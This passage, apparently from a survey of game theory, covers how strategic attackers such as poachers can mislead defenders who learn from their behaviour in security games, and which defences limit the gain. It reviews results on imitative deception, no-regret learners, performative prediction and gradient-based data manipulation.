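Another approach is to correct LOLA's mistaken assumption about its opponent. A second-order LOLA player assumes that the opponent is a LOLA player, a third-order player assumes a second-order opponent, and so on, much like the levels of reasoning that Butler and colleagues use for deceptive attackers and wary defenders. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call a pair of update rules consistent if each is the right response to the other. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, if the sequence of orders converges, its limit is consistent, but the sequence may not converge. On the tandem game with a step size of 0.1, they found that the remaining inconsistency fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth order, but with a step size of 1 it rose from 128 to 131,072.

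COLA, the method Willi and colleagues propose, trains neural networks to output consistent updates directly, and it works at step sizes where the sequence diverges. They also disprove an earlier suggestion that LOLA players leave good resting points because of their false assumption about each other. They give a pair of consistent rules for the tandem game that preserves none of the stable resting points, and the COLA players in their experiments did not preserve them either.

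## What can be proved about manipulating a learner

Gradient methods search for a good attack on a particular learner, while theorists ask how much any attack could gain against a whole class of learners. Their answers depend mainly on what the attacker can pretend to be and how the defender uses the data.

### Imitating another attacker

Gan and colleagues study a defender who learns the attacker's payoffs by trying a series of coverages and observing the replies. The attacker can reply as if it had different payoffs. In the example with one guard and targets A and B, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker, an honest attacker gets 3/4 and the defender gets −1/4. If the attacker behaves as if A were also worth 1, the defender learns to split the guard's time equally. The attacker then strikes A, where success is really worth 3, and gets 3/2, while the defender gets −1/2.

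The equal split is the defender's maximin strategy, the coverage that does best against an attack on whichever target is worst for her. It guarantees her the maximin value

$$M = \max_c \min_i U^d_i(c_i),$$

and she needs only her own payoffs to calculate it. Gan and colleagues prove that this outcome is general. If the attacker can imitate any payoffs for which success is better than failure at every target, one of its optimal lies leads the defender to a maximin strategy. Since she could have worked out that strategy before observing a single attack, learning gains her nothing.

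The proof rests on a lower limit to the coverage of the attacked target. The defender can always get at least $M$ by committing to her maximin strategy, so she will not settle for less, whatever the attacker leads her to believe. If she expects an attack on target $t$, her coverage there must satisfy

$$c_t \ge \max\left\{0, \; \frac{M - P^d_t}{R^d_t - P^d_t}\right\}.$$

The attacker wants this coverage to be as low as possible. A maximin strategy can hold coverage at its lower limit on every target at once, so an attacker who induces the defender to play it can strike whichever target it likes best. In the example, $M$ is −1/2 and the limit is 1/2 at both targets, so the attacker can earn at most 3/2 at A or 1/2 at B by lying.

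Nguyen and Xu, in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove the same theorem and illustrate it with one guard and three targets. A successful attack gives the attacker 2 at target 1 and 1 at each of the others, and the defender loses 3, 2 and 0 respectively. Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target a third of the time, the attacker strikes target 3, and both get 1/3. If the attacker tells the best lie, the defender covers the targets with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the attacker strikes the unguarded target 3 and gets 1, while the defender gets 0. The attacker would prefer to find target 1 unguarded, but no lie can achieve that, because a defender who expected an attack there would move the guard back.

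Nguyen and Xu also show that the attacker has no reason to lie in a zero-sum game, because the defender plays the maximin strategy even against an honest attacker. In other games, pretending that the game is zero-sum is often the best lie. Gan and colleagues prove that this lie is optimal whenever the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none full protection. In that case, every optimal lie leads to the same coverage. A defender would find the zero-sum lie hard to rule out, since she might expect an attacker to want the opposite of what she wants.

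Both papers assume that the attacker keeps pretending indefinitely, even after the defender has settled on a strategy. Gan and colleagues note that the attacker could sometimes gain more by dropping the pretence, though this would alert the defender. They also ignore what either side gains or loses during learning, reasoning that learning is short and the resulting strategy lasts a long time. A poacher who expects to be caught within a month might not benefit from pretending.

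### Committing to a policy

The lie succeeds because the defender plays whatever strategy she learns is optimal. Suppose instead that whenever she learns that an equal split is best, she guards A half of the time but B only 49% of the time. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would now strictly prefer B, so the deceiver must strike B to keep up the pretence. That earns it 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have earned by being honest.

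Gan and colleagues turn this adjustment into a general countermeasure. The defender announces a policy, which fixes a coverage and an expected target for every attacker type she might learn. The attacker then decides which type to imitate. Gan and colleagues shift all payoffs so that none is negative, then divide the defender's payoff against each type by what she would have got if that type had been honest. The lowest of these ratios is the policy's efficiency. They use ratios because comparing policies by her worst payoff does not help her choose one: no policy can earn more than $M$ against a truly zero-sum attacker, and a naive defender already earns at least that.

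How much a policy helps depends on which attackers the defender has to allow for. In the two-target example, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs gives her 3/4 against the honest attacker and 1/2 against the deceiver, a ratio of 2/3. If the only possible attackers are this one and one who values both targets equally, the 49% adjustment raises the efficiency to almost 1. If there could also be an attacker who values B at 3 and A at 1, the best possible efficiency falls back to 2/3, because whichever target the policy assigns to the attacker with equal values, one of the other two gains by imitating it.

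For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues find the best policy by testing one efficiency after another. For each efficiency, their algorithm goes through the types, starting with the one that would be best for the defender if honest. For each type, it looks for coverage just high enough to secure the defender's required share and to stop earlier types from imitating that type. The resulting policy makes honesty optimal for every type. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the numbers of resources, targets and types, whereas the same problem is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

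When the list of types is infinite or unknown, they suggest a rule based on quantal response. The coverage the defender learns usually leaves the imitated type indifferent between several targets. She can steer it to any of these by lowering the coverage there very slightly, and the rule picks one at random, favouring those that are better for her. An honest attacker does not mind which target it gets, but a deceiver does. In the example, the deceiver would have to strike A or B with equal probability, so its expected payoff would be 1, which is less than 3/2 but still more than it would get by being honest.

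### Deceiving a leader in other games

The maximin theorem depends on the structure of security games, in which the attacker always wants less coverage on its target and the defender always wants more. Nguyen and Xu describe a game without this structure in which the theorem fails. Two players choose between opera and basketball, and both get nothing if they go to different events. If they meet at the opera, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If they meet at the basketball, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. An honest follower ends up at the opera and gets 1. If the follower pretends that it will go to the basketball regardless, the leader goes there too, and the follower gets 2. If it instead led the leader to play her maximin strategy, which picks the opera a third of the time, it would get only 4/3.

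Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that, in any finite Stackelberg game, a follower can lead the leader to commit to $x$, with the follower replying $j$, if and only if this outcome gives the leader at least her maximin value. Meeting at the basketball gives the leader 1, and her maximin value is 2/3, so the follower can induce this outcome. To find its best lie, the follower solves one linear program for each of its actions, maximising its own true payoff subject to the leader receiving at least her maximin value. It can then construct the false payoffs in polynomial time.

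One direction of the proof is easy, because a leader who expects less than her maximin value will switch to her maximin strategy. For the other direction, the follower threatens to answer every commitment except $x$ with the reply that is worst for the leader, so she expects no more than her maximin value from any other commitment. Making the threat believable is harder, because a leader who asks about payoffs might notice that no payoff matrix could produce these replies. Birmpas and colleagues show how to construct a matrix that leads her to the same outcome, though not always through the same threats.

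A follower can earn much more by lying than by being honest. In one example, the leader earns 1 if she plays row 1 and the follower plays column 1, and nothing otherwise. Column 1 pays the follower 1 if the leader plays row 2, and nothing if she plays row 1. Column 2 always pays the follower a fixed amount, say 0.1. The leader wants to play row 1 as often as she can while keeping the follower on column 1, so she plays it 90% of the time, and the follower earns 0.1 on average. If the follower pretends that column 2 pays 0.99, the leader can play row 1 only 1% of the time, and the follower earns 0.99 on average.

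If the follower claimed a payoff of 1 in column 2, every commitment would be equally bad for the leader, and she might choose one that the follower did not want. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can usually avoid such ties. If the leader has a single best action against each of the follower's actions, the follower can get within any chosen margin of its best payoff with a lie that leaves her only one optimal commitment. They leave open how to compute the leader's best policy when the follower can report any payoffs.

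### When the defender suspects a lie

The defender in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) knows that any attack might be meant to mislead her, whereas the leader in these models believes what she learns. The attacker has one of several types, and the defender knows each type's payoffs and probability. The two sides move simultaneously in each of a fixed number of rounds, and the defender updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule after each attack. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side plays its best reply to the other after every history that occurs, and the defender's beliefs are consistent with how the types behave.

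Such a defender limits what a lie can do, because the more often a type lies, the less each lie shifts her belief. Suppose that two types are equally likely, that type 1 prefers to attack A, and that type 2 always attacks B. If type 1 attacks B one time in five, an attack on B lowers the probability she gives to type 1 from 1/2 to 1/6, but if type 1 always attacks B, the probability stays at 1/2.

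An equilibrium always exists because the game is finite. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in at least one equilibrium, both sides' strategies depend on past attacks but not on past patrols, since the attacks alone determine the defender's beliefs. This makes the equilibrium easier to compute, but the number of attack histories still grows exponentially. With five targets, there are 25 histories after two attacks and 3,125 after five.

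Nguyen and colleagues prove a narrower result for a defender who commits to a mixed strategy before each attack. With two targets, two attacker types and one guard, and assuming that the defender does not randomise between commitments, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker takes the best immediate payoff each time. This gives some support to the common assumption of a myopic attacker, but only in the smallest case. The deceiver in Gan and colleagues' example also faced one guard and two targets, and it gained because the defender assumed its replies were honest. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium exists in larger games with commitment.

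### Learners with no regret

A defender can choose her actions without modelling the attacker by keeping a running score of what each action would have earned and favouring those with the highest scores. Her regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all rounds and what she actually earned. A no-regret rule makes her average regret per round shrink towards zero.

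Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much an attacker can gain against such a rule. Their benchmark is the attacker's Stackelberg value $V$, the most it can get by committing to a mixed strategy and letting the defender reply. In the two-target example $V$ is 3/2, the same as the attacker got by imitation. If the attacker attacks each target half the time, the defender is indifferent about which target to guard, and she guards B if ties go the attacker's way.

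Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker can get arbitrarily close to $V$ per round against any no-regret defender, provided that none of her actions is weakly dominated, meaning never better than some mixture of her other actions. The attacker plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly best for her. Every other reply then adds at least a fixed amount to her regret. Her regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the fraction of rounds in which she gives another reply shrinks to zero.

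The attacker cannot get more than $V$ if the payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the defender has only two actions. With three actions, many common learning rules are vulnerable in some games. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based rules, which rarely choose an action whose total score is well behind the best. These include multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3. The proof uses a game like the one below, where the attacker picks the row, the defender picks the column, and each cell gives the attacker's payoff first.

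| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker's Stackelberg value is 0. It earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the defender plays Right, but the defender prefers Mid if the attacker commits to Bottom more than half of the time. Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the defender always picks the column with the highest total payoff for her so far. The attacker plays Top for the first 500 rounds, which brings her totals to 50 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right. It then switches to Bottom. The total for Left falls below 0 after about 50 more rounds, but the total for Mid takes all 500 to return to 0, so the defender plays Right for the last 450 rounds. The attacker earns 2 in each of those rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

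The defender has no regret, because she earned a total of 0 and no single column would have earned her more. But if she had played Mid on the 450 occasions when she played Right, she would have earned 450. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing what she earned with what she would have earned if she had replaced each action, wherever she used it, with another.

Deng and colleagues prove that the attacker cannot get more than $V$ per round in the long run if the defender's swap regret also vanishes on average. To see why, we can group the rounds by the defender's action. Within each group that makes up a non-negligible share of the rounds, her action must be close to a best reply to the attacker's average behaviour in that group, because otherwise she would gain by swapping it for another. The attacker therefore earns about what it would have got by committing to that average behaviour,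 which is at most $V$. The same argument applies to a defender with two actions, because a no-regret rule then has no swap regret either. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that a no-swap-regret learner avoids this kind of manipulation because it tracks payoffs separately for each action it took.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) also gives the converse: every no-regret rule that holds all attackers to their Stackelberg value must be a no-swap-regret rule. No-swap-regret rules are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other rule does better in the long run against every possible attacker. Known conversions turn an ordinary no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one. The protection is limited, though, because $V$ may already be a bad outcome for the defender, as in the two-target example, where she lost 1/2.

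An attacker's best plan against a mean-based rule is harder to find. Deng and colleagues treat the defender's running totals as a state that the attacker steers, which turns the attack into a control problem. They did not know how to solve it exactly, even with unlimited computing time.

The attacker also needs to know the defender's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that an attacker who knows only that these payoffs are one of two candidates cannot guarantee its Stackelberg value. For every method the attacker uses, some no-regret rule keeps it below that value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two cases. The result does not cover every narrower class of rules, and the paper cites earlier work in which an attacker could learn to steer a defender whose regret stays low over every stretch of rounds.

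The ranking of the defender's learning rules can reverse when the attacker does not know its Stackelberg strategy in advance. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs a game in which an attacker can learn this strategy in polynomially many rounds against any no-swap-regret defender, but needs exponentially many against a mean-based one. A rule that responds more predictably is also easier to probe. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) considers uncertainty on the defender's side, and studies which learning rule she should commit to when she knows only a probability distribution over the attacker's payoffs.

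Facing several defenders can also hurt the attacker. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the attacker gets less than its Stackelberg value. The attacker can still guarantee itself the value of a benchmark in which the learners coordinate their replies through a correlated equilibrium.

### Stable points and optimal points

Retraining can go wrong even if no attacker plans ahead. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a learner whose model changes the data that it will later see. Deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $D(\theta)$. The learner's true objective, the performative risk, is the expected loss of a model on the data that the model itself brings about:

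$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

A performatively optimal model minimises the loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. If people change their data in response to a classifier, the optimal model is the learner's Stackelberg equilibrium. Retraining is instead a search for a stable model, because each round treats the current data as fixed. Each round sets the gradient for those fixed data to zero, but the total gradient, which includes the effect of the model on the data, may not be zero.

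Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the stable and optimal points with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is −1 or 1, and the outcome is 1 with probability $\frac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence. The learner predicts $\frac12 + \theta X$, and its loss is the squared error. The stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal point is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and a start at $\theta = 0$, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25, while the optimum is 0.333. The risk is 0.1875 at the stable point and 0.1833 at the optimum, so in this case retraining does only slightly worse than the optimum.

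Their convergence theorem has three assumptions. The distribution must not be too sensitive to the model: a change in the parameters may move it by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the change, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel. The loss must be strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\alpha$. Its gradient must also change at a rate of at most $\beta$ as either the parameters or the data change. Retraining then converges to a unique stable point if

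$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The proof shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction. In the coin example, each round divides the remaining error by five.

Without these assumptions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a defender predicts the chance of an attack on a building, and the attacker strikes exactly when her prediction is below one half. If she predicts 0, an attack comes and retraining moves her prediction to 1. Then no attack comes, and retraining moves it back to 0. Perdomo and colleagues use the mathematics of this example to show that a stable point need not exist. They also construct cases where retraining fails when only one of the assumptions is violated, including cases where $\varepsilon$ equals or exceeds $\alpha/\beta$.

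A second theorem limits the distance between the two kinds of point. If the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the data change, then

$$\|\theta_{\text{opt}} - \theta_{\text{stable}}\| \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

Let $d$ be the distance between the two points. On the stable model's own data, switching to the optimal model raises the loss by at least $\alpha d^2/2$, because of the curvature. The change in the data can then lower the loss by at most $L\varepsilon d$. Since the optimal model is at least as good overall, $\alpha d^2/2$ cannot exceed $L\varepsilon d$, which gives the bound. The bound is useful when the data react weakly, but it allows a large gap when they react strongly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and give conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so that a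 learner can minimise it directly. A convex ordinary loss does not guarantee a convex performative risk, which Perdomo and colleagues show can be concave even when retraining converges.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable point becomes PPAD-hard as soon as the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ passes 1. The problem is then at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The paper also proves that any retraining algorithm may need exponentially many rounds in this regime. Some of the hardness carries over to strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. Below 1, retraining converges to the stable point only in the limit, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice learners stop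 once the updates are small enough.

These theorems do not cover attackers who anticipate how the defender will learn. They assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, so the attacker reacts to the current model but does not try to influence the next one.

### Learners that react slowly

*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) also leaves out attackers who anticipate the defender's learning. The defender, or leader, uses contextual information, such as data from motion sensors in a park, to predict which type of attacker will come next. The paper defines a measure of complexity that determines the lowest regret she can achieve, whatever the sequence of contexts. But the result assumes that she finds out the attacker's true type after each round and that every attacker gives its best reply to her current strategy.

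Haghtalab and colleagues calculate how little an attacker that does plan ahead will give up to mislead a slow defender. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the defender waits $D$ rounds before using any observation. A lie told now cannot affect her behaviour until then. Even if it gained the attacker a full point in every later round, with discount factor $\gamma$ those gains would be worth at most

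$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The attacker will therefore never sacrifice more than this amount in the current round. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 21 rounds or fewer guarantees nothing, because the bound is still above 1, the most the attacker could sacrifice. The bound falls below 0.1 with a delay of 44 rounds and below 0.01 with a delay of 66.

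Small lies remain possible, so the defender also needs a learning method that tolerates them. In a security game, an attacker who is nearly indifferent between two targets can misreport its preference and lose almost nothing. Earlier algorithms solved a separate problem for each target and required the exact point where the attacker's preference changed. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that all these problems have the same solution if the defender chooses the one that uses her resources most conservatively. Their algorithm, Clinch, can approach this solution from any direction and tolerates small errors. It needs a number of observations roughly proportional to the number of targets $n$, while the best earlier method needed about $n^3$.

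Waiting increases the defender's regret, because she plays worse strategies while she learns. The simplest way to implement the delay is to run $D$ copies of the algorithm in turn, which can multiply the regret by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues achieve lower regret by processing observations in batches. In security games, the regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the attacker's patience adds a term proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of multiplying the regret. If the defender does not know $\gamma$, she can run several copies with longer and longer delays and keep only the conclusions they have in common, but the patience factor then multiplies the regret instead of adding to it.

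The method works only against an attacker that discounts the future. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay needed to bring the bound below 0.1 rises from 44 rounds to 688. Deng and colleagues consider attackers that do not discount, and no finite delay gives this kind of guarantee against them.

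## Simulated security games in which the attacker shapes the data

Theorists have worked out the attacker's best deception in several kinds of security game, but their results do not show how much it helps the attacker in a typical game. To estimate this, researchers generate games with random payoffs, compute a deceptive attack for each, and average the results. The defenders in the simulations below naively treat the recorded attacks as honest.

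### From attack counts to patrols

Nguyen and colleagues solve the deceptive poacher's three-level problem with an algorithm called GAMBO. In the learning phase of their game, the defender estimates $\lambda$ from attacks recorded under several patrols, and in the planning phase she commits to the best patrol against that estimate. All the poachers value the targets alike and the defender knows these values, so she only has to learn $\lambda$. The deceptive poacher adds attacks during the learning phase and strikes whichever target is worth most to him in the planning phase.

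Let $z_i^m$ be the number of recorded attacks on target $i$ under patrol $m$, and let $x^*$ be the patrol that the defender finally chooses. The attacks change $\lambda$, $\lambda$ changes the patrol, and the patrol changes the attacker's payoff, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial U^a}{\partial z_i^m} = \sum_j \frac{\partial U^a}{\partial x^*_j} \, \frac{d x^*_j}{d\lambda} \, \frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial z_i^m}.$$

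GAMBO gets the last factor by implicit differentiation. At the most likely $\lambda$, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. With a single patrol, this happens when the attackers' average utility in the records equals the average that the model predicts. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial z_i} = \frac{U^a_i - \bar{U}(\lambda)}{N \, V(\lambda)},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded attacks, and $\bar U$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the attacker's utility under the model. (With several patrols, the denominator is the sum of $N V$ over all of them.) An extra attack on a target worth less than the mean lowers $\lambda$, and an extra attack on one worth more raises it.

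The first factor, the effect of the patrol on the payoff, has a kink wherever the attacker's best target changes. GAMBO smooths the kinks by treating the rational attacker as a quantal responder with a very large $\lambda$, which allows ordinary differentiation.

The middle factor is the hardest, because there is no formula for the best patrol. GAMBO again uses implicit differentiation, which requires each $\lambda$ to have only one best patrol. Uniqueness is not obvious, since the defender's expected utility can have several peaks.

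Nguyen and colleagues prove it with the help of GOSAQ, an existing method for planning against quantal response. GOSAQ tests whether any patrol can earn the defender at least $r$, and finds the highest such $r$ by binary search. A patrol $x$ passes the test if

$$\sum_i e^{\lambda U^a_i(x_i)} \left( r - U^d_i(x_i) \right) \le 0.$$

The left side is not convex in the coverage, but substituting $y_i = e^{-\lambda (R^a_i - P^a_i) x_i}$ makes it strictly convex, so only one patrol minimises it. At the highest achievable $r$, the minimum is zero and every optimal patrol attains it, so there can be only one optimal patrol. The argument holds only for $\lambda > 0$, because at $\lambda = 0$ every $y_i$ equals 1 whatever the coverage.

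GAMBO then differentiates the optimality conditions of the convex problem. The highest achievable $r$ also changes with $\lambda$, so the algorithm treats it as one more unknown. Holding $r$ constant would give the wrong derivative, for the same reason that a fixed-model gradient does. A game with $T$ targets gives $3T + 2$ linear equations, or 122 for 40 targets.

With all three factors, the attacker can improve its attack counts step by step. GAMBO allows fractional attacks during the search and returns the counts to the nearest permitted values after each step.

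In a game with five recorded patrols and 40 targets, the attacker chooses 200 attack counts, but they affect the patrol only through $\lambda$. Butler and colleagues prove that if attacks can be fractional, the values of $\lambda$ a deceiver can produce form an interval. The attacker is in effect choosing one point in this interval, and could also search the interval directly.

### What a lie costs and what it earns

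In the running example with one guard and targets A and B, an equal split of the guard's time makes A worth 1.5 to the attacker and B worth 0.5. Quantal response depends only on differences in utility, so we can treat these values as 1 and 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\lambda$ is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of attacks on A to attacks on B. If honest attackers strike A 40 times and B 10 times, the defender estimates $\lambda = \ln 4$, or about 1.39.

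Now a rational attacker adds 25 attacks. If they all go to B, the totals are 40 and 35, and $\lambda$ falls to about 0.13. If they all go to A, the totals are 65 and 10, and $\lambda$ rises to about 1.87. These are the ends of the interval that Butler and colleagues describe. Attacks on B have more influence because the model gives B a lower probability. At totals of 40 and 10, the formula above gives a change in $\lambda$ of −0.1 for an extra attack on B and +0.025 for one on A.

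Each attack on B earns the attacker 1 less than an attack on A, so deceiving the defender lowers the attacker's payoff by 25 during the learning phase. GAMBO ignores this loss because its objective includes only the planning-phase payoff.

The attacker benefits by facing a patrol that is better for him to attack. In this example the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, which determines her best patrol for each estimate. The table also includes the equilibrium, where she knows the attacker is rational.

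| Rational attacker's 25 attacks | Learned $\lambda$ | Coverage of A afterwards | Attacker's payoff per later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on B (deceptive) | 0.13 | 62.5% | 1.125 |
| All on A (honest) | 1.87 | 63.3% | 1.102 |
| Equilibrium, no learning | – | 75% | 0.75 |

The lie lowers $\lambda$ by more than 90% but moves the guard by less than one percentage point. The middle factor of the chain rule is tiny here because, at $\lambda = 1.39$, raising $\lambda$ by one unit would raise the coverage of A by only about 0.6 percentage points. The deceiver gains about 0.023 per later attack, so it would need more than 1,000 later attacks to recover the 25 it gave up. An attacker who accounted for this loss would probably be honest in this game.

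With 30 attacks on B instead of 25, the totals would be equal and $\lambda$ would be 0. The defender would then expect half of the attacks at each target however she divided the guard's time, and her average loss would always be 1/2. The uniqueness proof does not cover this case, and the attacker's payoff could be anything from 0.75 to 3, depending on how the defender broke the tie.

### GAMBO in random games

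Nguyen and colleagues tested GAMBO on games with 40 targets and random payoffs. For each game they drew five patrols at random, and for each patrol they sampled 50 attacks by an honest attacker that followed quantal response with a fixed $\lambda$. They then added a rational attacker that either deceived the defender or struck its own best target even during the learning phase. In both cases the defender learned from the combined attacks. Each data point is an average over more than 3,000 games.

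Deception gave the rational attacker a much higher average payoff and the defender a much lower one. The deceiver did this by pushing the learned $\lambda$ down to a very small value, while an honest rational attacker pushed it up. The deceiver earned more as its share of the attacks grew. It earned less when the honest attacker was more rational because, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the honest attacks then had a greater effect on the estimate. Extra guards helped the defender roughly in proportion to their number, but did not protect her estimate of $\lambda$, which stayed about the same.

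The gains are much larger than in the two-target example, probably because of the defender's payoffs. A defender who believes that $\lambda$ is close to 0 expects attacks everywhere, so she guards the targets where protection matters most to her. In a random game with 40 targets, these are often not the ones the attacker wants. In the two-target example, she cares equally about both targets, so a low estimate of $\lambda$ gives her no reason to move the guard away from A.

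Two features of the design favour the attacker. First, before choosing its own attacks, it knows where the honest attacks fall, the payoffs, the recorded patrols and the defender's method of learning. A real poacher would have to know where everyone else had set snares. Second, some experiments include deceivers who account for up to about 90% of all attacks, which no longer fits the scenario of one clever poacher among many. The improvement when deceivers make a small share of the attacks is therefore more relevant to wildlife parks than the improvement when they make a large share.

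### Keeping up an imitation

GAMBO's attacker stops pretending once the defender has chosen a patrol. By contrast, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues study an attacker who picks a value of $\lambda$ and acts according to it in both phases. This attacker is the only one in the game, so the defender learns exactly the $\lambda$ that the attacker imitates.

They give an example with one guard and two targets. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first.

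| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Guard at target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Against an honest attacker, the defender always guards target 1. The attacker still strikes there, because it gets 1 at target 1 and 0 at target 2, and the defender gets 10. If the attacker instead chooses targets at random, the defender learns $\lambda = 0$. Guarding target 1 would now give her −45 on average, because half of the attacks would hit target 2, where she loses 100 each time. She therefore guards target 2 and gets −9.5 on average, while the attacker gets 4.5. If the attacker then stopped pretending and struck only target 1, it would get 10 and she would get −20.

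To maintain the imitation, the attacker must keep making deliberate mistakes, which lower its expected payoff. For any fixed patrol, that payoff rises with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the variance of the attacker's utility across targets, the same quantity as $V$ in GAMBO's derivative. An imitator therefore wants the highest $\lambda$ that still misleads the defender.

This loss also explains why an imitator should be honest in a zero-sum game. The defender chooses the patrol that minimises the attacker's payoff for whatever $\lambda$ the attacker imitates, and random mistakes can only reduce that payoff further. But this result assumes that the attacker keeps imitating. An attacker that stops, like the one in GAMBO, can strike its best target, which in a zero-sum game is worth at least as much to it as its equilibrium payoff, whatever the patrol.

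In the experiments of Nguyen, Vu and co-workers, the attacker chose $\lambda$ from a grid of values up to 10, and each data point was an average over 100 games. The imitator usually chose a small $\lambda$ and received well above its equilibrium payoff. As the game came closer to zero-sum, it chose larger values of $\lambda$ and its gain over equilibrium shrank.

An imitator may not know exactly which $\lambda$ the defender will learn. Rangers, for example, find only some of the snares, so their estimate may differ from the $\lambda$ behind the attacks. *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* (Nguyen and Yadav, 2022) assumes that the estimate can fall anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of the imitated value. The attacker then chooses the $\lambda$ that gives it the highest payoff under the worst estimate in that range.

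This problem again has three levels, but the solution is simple if the defender's possible estimates form a finite grid. Suppose the grid is 0, 0.9, 1.7 and 2.3, and $\delta = 0.5$. If the attacker imitates any value below 0.4, the only estimate within reach is 0, so the defender uses the same patrol throughout this range. Since the attacker earns more from a higher $\lambda$ against the same patrol, the best choice in this range is just below 0.4. The same reasoning applies to every range of values with the same set of possible estimates, so the attacker has to check only the upper end of each. The number of ranges grows in proportion to the size of the grid.

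In the simulations, the attacker could imitate values from 0 to 5. When it knew the defender's estimate exactly, its payoff was 61% higher than an honest attacker's in equilibrium. With an error of $\delta = 0.25$, its payoff was 4% lower than with perfect knowledge, but still about 55% above the equilibrium payoff. The payoff fell roughly linearly as $\delta$ grew. An error of 0.25 is small on a scale from 0 to 5, so the 4% loss is weak evidence about what happens when rangers miss most of the snares.

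The error in this model is also symmetric and has a known limit, but rangers who search some parts of the park more thoroughly than others will make errors that depend on where attacks happen. An attacker would then need to predict which attacks the rangers will find as well as how they will interpret them.

### Lying over several rounds

Rangers keep learning and revising their patrols over time. In Nguyen and Sinha's repeated game, the defender relearns and replans in every round, and the attacker's objective includes the immediate loss from attacking a poor target. The attacker makes up to 50 attacks per round, and no honest attackers add data of their own.

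An attack in round 1 affects the rest of the game in two ways. It stays in the data the defender learns from in every later round. It also changes the patrol in round 2, and because the records pair each attack with the patrol it faced, the defender interprets the round 2 attacks differently when she fits her model in round 3. An attack in the final round affects no later round, so the attacker has no reason to mislead the defender then.

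To follow these effects, Nguyen and Sinha unroll the defender's calculations instead of using GAMBO's equations, which apply only to quantal response. Their attacker assumes that the defender fits her model by gradient descent. If $\theta^i$ is the vector of model parameters after step $i$ of the fit in round $t$, $H$ is the gradient of her training loss and $\alpha$ is the step size, then an attack $z_s$ in an earlier round $s$ changes the parameters by

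$$\frac{d\theta^i}{dz_s} = \frac{d\theta^{i-1}}{dz_s} - \alpha \left[ \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_s} + \sum_{k=s+1}^{t-1} \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_k} \frac{dx_k}{dz_s} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} \frac{d\theta^{i-1}}{dz_s} \right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the attack's direct effect as data. The sum is its indirect effect through the patrols $x_k$ in the intervening rounds, and the last term carries forward the changes from previous steps of the fit. The attacker unrolls the planning of each patrol in the same way. After every step, the defender may have to move her parameters or coverage back into the permitted range, and the attacker differentiates through this correction implicitly.

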